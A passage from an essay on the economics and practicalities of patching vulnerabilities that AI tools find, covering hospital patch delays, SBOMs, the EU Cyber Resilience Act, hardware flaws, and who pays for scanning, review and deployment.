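$$\text{share repaired} = k \times b \times i$$

Here $k$ is the share of affected printers whose manufacturer knows they contain Thumbkit, $b$ is the share of those for which the manufacturer ships a fix, and $i$ is the share of those whose owners install it. With invented values of 80%, 60% and 50%, only 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of the printers are repaired, even though no single share is very low.

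### How long hospitals take

IFP's Operation Patchlight reports that hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply a critical security update, and that 53% of medical equipment in American hospitals contains critical vulnerabilities. It also reports that 61% of hospitals say ransomware has affected clinical care, and 17% say it has led to serious patient harm.

The essay doesn't explain how these figures were measured. For health-care statistics, its reading list cites a 2024 presentation by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, which may be the source of some of them. ARPA-H says publicly that vendors of consumer products can patch flaws in days or weeks, while health-care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale". That is roughly consistent with 491 days, so it's reasonable to say that hospitals often take more than a year. The exact number is less certain,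 because it isn't clear whether the count starts when a flaw becomes public or when the manufacturer releases an update. The average may also leave out equipment that was never updated.

The ransomware figures are weaker evidence for patching, because criminals also get in with stolen passwords. The IFP itself notes that many breaches happen because organisations haven't adopted basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

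ARPA-H says the variety of connected equipment makes hospitals hard to keep up to date, and that the devices most critical to patients are among the least protected. Installing updates is also physical work. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 infusion pumps, and a technician needs 15 minutes to find each one, make sure no patient is using it, install the update and test it. Updating every pump once would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work.

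ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme funds tools meant to let hospitals secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months", according to *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. Hospitals will have to show whether the tools achieve that goal.

### What an SBOM can and can't do

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components and their versions, so a manufacturer or owner can search thousands of products for wolfSSL in seconds. In December 2025, an automated check of the SBOMs for three Windows builds of MariaDB found wolfSSL 5.8.0 in all of them, according to MariaDB's *SBOM vulnerability CVE-2025-11931 (ES)*. The check was for an earlier flaw, fixed in 5.8.4, but the certificate flaw also affects 5.8.0. Anyone who had kept those SBOMs could have used them to find the three builds as soon as the new CVE appeared.

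An owner who knew only that a server ran MariaDB could easily have misjudged whether the wolfSSL flaw affected it, since the Windows builds contain wolfSSL while Red Hat's use OpenSSL. A vendor can settle such questions by stating whether a flaw affects a particular product. The usual format is VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), whose possible statuses are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". Red Hat and Microsoft both published machine-readable "not affected" statements for the wolfSSL flaw, so a customer's inventory software can dismiss the alert automatically.

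*Binary analysis* offers an independent check on the vendor's answer, which the owner would otherwise have to trust. An analyst unpacks the firmware and searches the compiled code for signs of a known library, such as a version label, an unusual error message or a recognisable sequence of instructions. This can reveal a copy of the library that the manufacturer pasted in and forgot. The search can fail if the manufacturer has encrypted the firmware, or if the compiler has rearranged the code so much that it no longer resembles the original. AI agents should make this analysis easier, since Mythos Preview could already analyse the Windows kernel well enough to exploit it. Attackers can use the same method to find devices that contain an unpatched library.

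| Method | What it could reveal about the printer | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | It contains Thumbkit 1.9 | Pasted code, local changes, build settings |
| VEX statement | The flaw does or doesn't affect this model | Anything the manufacturer got wrong or hasn't assessed |
| Binary analysis | Code in the firmware matches the faulty loader | Encrypted or heavily altered code, and whether an attacker can reach it |

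None of the three methods installs a fix. A hospital may learn from a perfect SBOM that a scanner contains the flaw, but it still lacks the source code to rebuild the firmware and the key to sign it. In the printer example, complete SBOMs would raise $k$ from 80% to 100% and the share repaired from 24% to 30%. Automatic updates that raised $i$ from 50% to 90% would increase the share repaired to 43%, even if $k$ stayed at 80%.

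### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the European Union, wherever the manufacturer is based. The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026. Most of the duties to build and maintain secure products don't apply until 11 December 2027.

| Applies from | What a manufacturer must do |
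|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product |
| | Send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround |
| | Report severe security incidents that affect its product, with the same first two deadlines |
| | Tell affected users about the flaw or incident and, where necessary, how to protect themselves |
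| 11 December 2027 | Sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings |
| | Keep a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies |
| | Fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge |
| | Support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time |
| | Report a flaw it finds in a component to whoever maintains that component, and share any fix it has written where appropriate |

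The reporting duties cover products that were already on the market, including old printers. But they apply only when a manufacturer knows that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, so they wouldn't force any manufacturer to report the wolfSSL flaw. The Act doesn't yet require manufacturers to ship a fix either.

The later duties should help much more. A manufacturer that has to support a printer for five years has a reason to keep its build tools, and under the last duty in the table, some maintainers should receive patches from companies that have so far only used their code. But products sold before December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so millions of today's devices won't be covered. The Act also excludes medical devices and cars, because other EU rules cover them. It covers hosted services only when they are part of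 a product, as with the online service that a smart doorbell needs to work.

The SBOM rule has two gaps too. If a company sold the photo site's software as a product, an SBOM with only top-level dependencies would list Albumkit but omit Thumbkit, which Albumkit uses through Mosaic. The Act also doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, so a hospital or outside scanning programme may never see them. Buyers could close both gaps by asking for a complete SBOM in the purchase contract.

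### When software can't repair the flaw

Some flaws are in the hardware. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. In the Spectre attacks, which researchers published in 2018, one program uses those traces to work out another program's data. Changes to operating systems and compilers make this harder and often slow the computer, but the processor still runs predicted instructions early. New processor designs can reduce the problem further, but they don't help devices already in use.

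A flaw in permanent memory can be even harder to deal with. The first code a phone runs when it starts is often stored in memory that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in this code, called checkm8, that affected several generations of iPhone. Apple could fix it in new chips but not in phones it had already sold. An attacker has to connect a cable to the phone, so the flaw is much less dangerous than one that works over the internet.

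An agent can find flaws like these and help write workarounds, but it can't repair the chip. In practice, flaws in a device whose maker has gone out of business can't be fixed either, so the owner has to make them harder to reach or less harmful.

*Isolation* is the most general defence. Siemens strongly recommends restricting network access to its industrial devices, even in an advisory about specific flaws. The office could put its printer on a separate network where only one print server can send it jobs. If that server has the repaired Thumbkit, it can open each image and save it as a new file, so the attacker's original never reaches the printer. Somebody could still plug in a memory stick holding a malicious image, so the office should also turn off the printer's USB port.

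Disabling a feature can be quicker than updating. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in MariaDB Community Server* recommended that people who couldn't update MariaDB immediately turn off a setting called `wsrep_notify_cmd`. That blocks only one of the flaws in the notice, so they still had to install the update. Turning off the combination of signature methods affected by the wolfSSL flaw would mean rebuilding the library, which the owner of a closed device can't do.

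Other defences limit what an attacker can do after getting in. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, because they help even when a patch arrives late. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic has also recruited 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems. Agents could help these defenders by checking which devices can reach one another and suggesting connections to remove, which doesn't require the devices' source code.

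All of these defences have drawbacks. A hospital scanner that can't reach the network also can't send its images to a doctor, and staff under pressure may reconnect it. The hospital should test any restriction with the people who use the machine and set a date to review the restriction. If the manufacturer has ended support and the scanner has to stay connected, the hospital should start planning to replace it.

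## What the work costs and who pays

Published prices for AI patching usually cover only the early steps, which makes the whole job look much cheaper than it is. The initial scan may cost a few dollars, but a hospital that spends 500 hours updating its infusion pumps, at $100 an hour, pays $50,000 for the last step.

Whoever runs the scan pays for *model use* (the text the model reads and writes) and *test environments* (the machines where agents build and crash programs). They also pay for *expert review*, unless they send their reports unchecked. *Maintainer time* and the work of a *release* come from the project, often from volunteers. Downstream users handle *deployment*, which involves testing the update, rebuilding products and stopping machines to install it.

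### niplav's $1.9 billion estimate

*Patching All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software* gives a median estimate of about $1.9 billion for fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. The top of that range is more than 5,000 times the bottom, so the estimate is a weak basis for a budget.

niplav had an AI write the model in Squiggle, a language for calculating with uncertain numbers, and then adjusted it. The essay starts from the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and assumes that a model good enough for security work would cost more. It also assumes that the job might have to be finished in under a year, before attackers get similar models, so nobody could wait for prices to fall.

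niplav thinks the result is too low, because it leaves out setting up the project, paying supervisors and reviewers, test machines, and flaws that arise only when several programs interact. The cost of installing the fixes isn't on that list either.

The mean is about $140 billion, more than 70 times the median. A few very expensive outcomes can do this. If the only possible costs were $31 million, $1.9 billion and $168 billion, all equally likely, the average would be $57 billion, nearly all of it from the last one. Estimates that multiply several uncertain numbers tend to have this lopsided shape, and statisticians often describe it with a lognormal distribution, for which

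$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how widely the logarithm of the cost is spread. niplav's range gives a $\sigma$ of about 2.6, which makes the mean about 30 times the median, or $58 billion. The mean niplav reports is higher, so either the model allows for more extreme costs or its simulation included a few by chance. The median is the better guide to a typical outcome, but the mean matters to a funder who has promised to pay whatever the job costs.

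*March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that people could reduce many of the other costs, but that the price of tokens "imposes a firm lower bound". Prices that researchers have measured since suggest that this bound isn't firm.

### What the measured prices count

| Measurement | Price | What it pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross's kernel test | About $3 per run | Reading code to find one flaw that was already public | Running the code, a fix, review |
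| *Antaeus* | About $27 per flaw | Model use to detect known flaws in 35 repositories | A fix, maintainers' time |
| *Revelio* | About $16 per flaw (calculated) | Finding 19 new memory flaws and confirming each with a crash | A fix, maintainers' time |
| AI Cyber Challenge | About $152 per success | Models and cloud computing for one successful submission | Engineers' pay, prizes, maintainers' time |

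The lowest cost figure comes from Slice, a tool by Gross, the researcher who ranked repositories with a language model. Slice found a memory flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server that another researcher had written about months earlier. Gross chose code known to contain a flaw, and Slice only read it. The test shows that a model can recognise such a flaw cheaply, but finding an unknown one could take many runs over many parts of the kernel.

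*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched seven projects for unknown flaws at a total cost of about $300, or $42 per project. A cheap model reads every file and suggests possible memory errors, then a stronger model tries to build inputs that trigger the most likely ones. The system reports a flaw only if a sanitizer detects the failure.

Scanning 100,000 projects would cost $4.2 million at $42 each, or $1 billion at the $10,000 that Anthropic spent on ffmpeg. Most projects are far smaller than ffmpeg, so scanning a very large number of them once would probably cost less than niplav's median.

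The agent program that runs the model, called the harness, also affects the price. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) gave several harnesses the same ten tasks and the same model. One solved all ten for $8.58, while another solved five for $49.34, more than 11 times as much per solved task. *Antaeus* (2026), a system that looks for mistakes in a program's logic, cost $27 per flaw, compared with $58 for a general agent. Continuous scanning can still be expensive. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that the security firm's token use would cost about $500,000 per employee per year, and reports that the findings needed heavy checking.

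Carney explains in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the competition's $152 figure is the cost of one success, though people often quote it as the price of a repair. A success could be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a judgment on somebody else's report, or a bundle that links these. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) calls the figure the cost per "competition task" and compares it with bug bounties of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

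The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, which implies about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Many of these must have involved the same flaws, because all the teams worked on the same code. Together the teams patched 43 inserted flaws and 11 real ones, at about $6,600 per flaw. (DARPA has since corrected the number of inserted flaws from 70 to 63, so the teams found 86% of them and patched 68%.) A programme wouldn't pay seven teams to do the same work, so $6,600 is too high for ordinary use. But it also leaves out the pay of the engineers who built the systems over two years.

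Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went on models. The rest paid for ordinary cloud computing, so test environments can cost more than the AI.

Expert review can cost more than running the AI models. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran two repair agents on flaws from the competition's final. The models cost $341, but checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. At $100 an hour, that is $8,000, more than 20 times the cost of the models. The review was necessary because 42% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

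### The cost of a fix that users install

The table estimates the cost of a deployed fix for a hypothetical programme that starts with 100 candidates. All the inputs are invented, and everyone's time costs $100 an hour. The last column shows the effect of doubling one cost or halving one share while the other inputs stay the same.

| Input | Assumed value | Cost for 100 candidates | Cost per deployed fix if twice as bad |
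|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | $20 per candidate | $2,000 | $9,700 |
| Test environments | $30 per candidate | $3,000 | $9,800 |
| Expert review | 3 hours per candidate | $30,000 | $12,500 |
| Share of candidates reported | 50%, so 50 reports | | $13,000 |
| Maintainer time | 4 hours per report | $20,000 | $11,500 |
| Share of reports that lead to a merged fix | 40%, so 20 fixes | | $15,000 |
| Release | 5 hours per merged fix | $10,000 | $10,500 |
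| Share of merged fixes that users install | 50%, so 10 fixes | | $16,000 |
| Deployment | 30 hours per installed fix | $30,000 | $12,500 |

The programme spends $95,000 and ends with 10 deployed fixes, or $9,500 each. At that price, niplav's $1.9 billion would pay for 200,000 fixes.

The cost per deployed fix depends most on the share of merged fixes that users install. If that share falls from 50% to 25%, the programme spends the same amount on scanning, review and releases but gets half as many deployed fixes. Free model use would lower the cost per fix only from $9,500 to $9,300.

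The deployment row is probably the least realistic, because 30 hours might cover a few large users but not thousands of small ones. Deploying the fix to one hospital's pumps would cost more than five times as much as the whole fix does in my example. My figure of 15 hours of expert review per merged fix may be too high. OpenAI's Patch the Planet gives each project one engineer for a week, which over 72 codebases would be 2,880 hours, or about six for each of its 472 merged patches.

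The finder pays $35,000 of the $95,000. The other 63% falls on maintainers and users, who may never have asked for the scan.

### Proposals and commitments

Brundage's Operation Patchlight, which IFP published, asks for $2.4 billion over three years from a mix of government, philanthropy and industry.

| Part | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, rest of 2025 | $100 million | Non-profit groups that scan and patch important open-source projects |
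| Fix, 2026 | $300 million | The same |
| Fix, 2027 | $1 billion | The same |
| Empower | $1 billion | Companies and non-profits that build AI tools for the defenders of critical infrastructure |

Separately, AI companies would give those defenders at least $1 billion worth of free or discounted AI a year for five years. Brundage notes that this would cost the companies much less than $1 billion a year, because they sell tokens at a profit.

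The "Fix" money would cover AI use and the labour of choosing codebases, inspecting flaws and patches, and contacting maintainers. The plan doesn't mention paying the maintainers for their time. "Empower" similarly funds people who build tools but not the technician who has to update the pumps.

Actual commitments have been smaller or have mostly taken another form. In March 2026, seven companies and company divisions gave $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That is about 4% of what Brundage wanted for open-source repair this year, though it is large compared with the roughly $20 million Alpha-Omega had previously given out in total. In August, Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits, which recipients can spend only on its models. The credits are for organisations that patch widely used projects, automate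 the work, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

OpenAI lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open source. In September it committed another $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, mostly over six months (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Open-source maintainers will share this with water utilities, local governments and community banks, and OpenAI doesn't state how much is set aside for maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that none of the $1 billion is cash.

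### Why credits don't pay maintainers

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a survey in which 60% of open-source maintainers were unpaid, and 61% of the unpaid maintainers worked alone. These maintainers are short of time, and they can't use Claude credits to pay rent or take a day off from their jobs.

Credits can add to maintainers' work. At $20 per candidate, $35 million would pay for 1.75 million candidates, and reviewing each for three hours would keep about 2,600 people busy for a year. Nobody plans to spend the fund that way, and credits spent on removing false reports and writing good patches do save maintainers time, though somebody still has to read those patches.

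In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. Reading 200 reports at four hours each would take one person 20 weeks of full-time work.

At $100 an hour, $12.5 million would buy 125,000 hours of that time, or about 60 people for a year. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund offers far more in cloud credits than in money. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, each project in the fund's spring session was to receive $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service and $10,000 in money, enough for about 100 hours at that rate.

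Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said when the $12.5 million was announced that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. A new reviewer needs months to learn a difficult codebase, and a volunteer with another job may have no more time to give, even for pay. Grants that last several years would help more than a single payment, because a maintainer could then afford to give up other work.

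### Who should pay

A fix in a public repository is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Suppose a Thumbkit fix costs $9,500 and saves each of 1,000 companies $500. Together they gain $500,000, but no company gains enough to justify paying for the fix alone, and each can hope that another will. A government can avoid this problem by collecting a little from everyone through taxes. niplav considers governments the best candidates, perhaps together with AI companies, and adds that a programme could start with the most important software and easily grow or shrink.

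There is some precedent for public funding. By niplav's figures, the EU's Next Generation Internet programme spent about €339 million on open-source software between 2018 and 2025. IFP puts the cost of cyber incidents in American health care at over $15 billion in 2023. Operation Patchlight would cost an average of $800 million a year, so preventing about 5% of those losses would cover it. It is uncertain whether the programme could prevent that much, because many of the losses come from stolen passwords and other problems that patches don't fix. Governments, like companies, are also tempted to let others pay, because a fix that the United States pays for protects every other country.

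The newsletter's author compared niplav's estimate with the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which cost large companies about $5 billion. The incident shows how much software failures can cost, but it is a weak argument for this programme. The fault was in a security company's own update, so a scan of open-source code wouldn't have caught it. Releasing fixes with too little testing could also cause more failures like it.

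The reason to charge AI companies is that their models made flaws cheap to find, for attackers as well as defenders, and their scanning programmes create much of the extra work. But the companies didn't introduce the flaws, and a charge on a few American ones wouldn't cover the developers of open-weight models, which attackers can also use.

It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that anyone who sends reports in bulk should offer to pay for the time it takes to assess them. At four hours per assessment, Anthropic's 5,087 reports would have cost about $2 million, which is small compared with $35 million in credits. Payment should depend on the hours worked, not on whether the maintainer accepts the report, so that nobody has a reason to call a harmless bug a vulnerability.

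Commercial users gain the most from open-source code and can pay through support contracts, as some of curl's users do. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, according to Poireault, far more than any charitable effort. But it concentrates on packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Companies will pay to fix the versions they run and to get those fixes quickly, while a library that matters mainly to small clinics may attract no money. Public funding would do the most good by supporting such libraries and helping hospitals and utilities install fixes that already exist.

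### Whether mature code was already hardened

The newsletter's author also doubted that niplav's plan was worth the cost, citing curl's low CVE counts as evidence that open-source software was already well hardened. The claim that few flaws remained has not held up. Hou and colleagues chose projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for five to eight years, a nearly ideal test of the objection, and still found 19 previously unknown memory flaws, seven of which have received CVEs. Resilient Cyber reports that by early 2026 Anthropic had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, including one in the Linux kernel that dated from 2003. Some of the twelve flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL had been in the code for decades.

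curl itself has fixed more than 100 bugs that AI tools helped to find. FAUN.dev, a newsletter for programmers, reports that the project expects about three times as many confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 as in any previous year.

The objection is more convincing as a claim about severity. Ten of the twelve OpenSSL flaws were low severity, and most of what OSS Scanner sent to curl was harmless. The newsletter's author had also said that not every bug is exploitable, and attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Years of testing seem to have removed many of the worst flaws from the best-maintained projects, but the scans still found a high-severity flaw in OpenSSL and one of curl's worst in a long time.

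Whether the work is worth its price therefore depends on which flaws a programme pays to fix. Scanning a hardened project is worth $42 even if it usually finds nothing serious, but getting a fix for a low-severity flaw onto users' machines often isn't worth $9,500, unless the fix can go out with an update they would install anyway.
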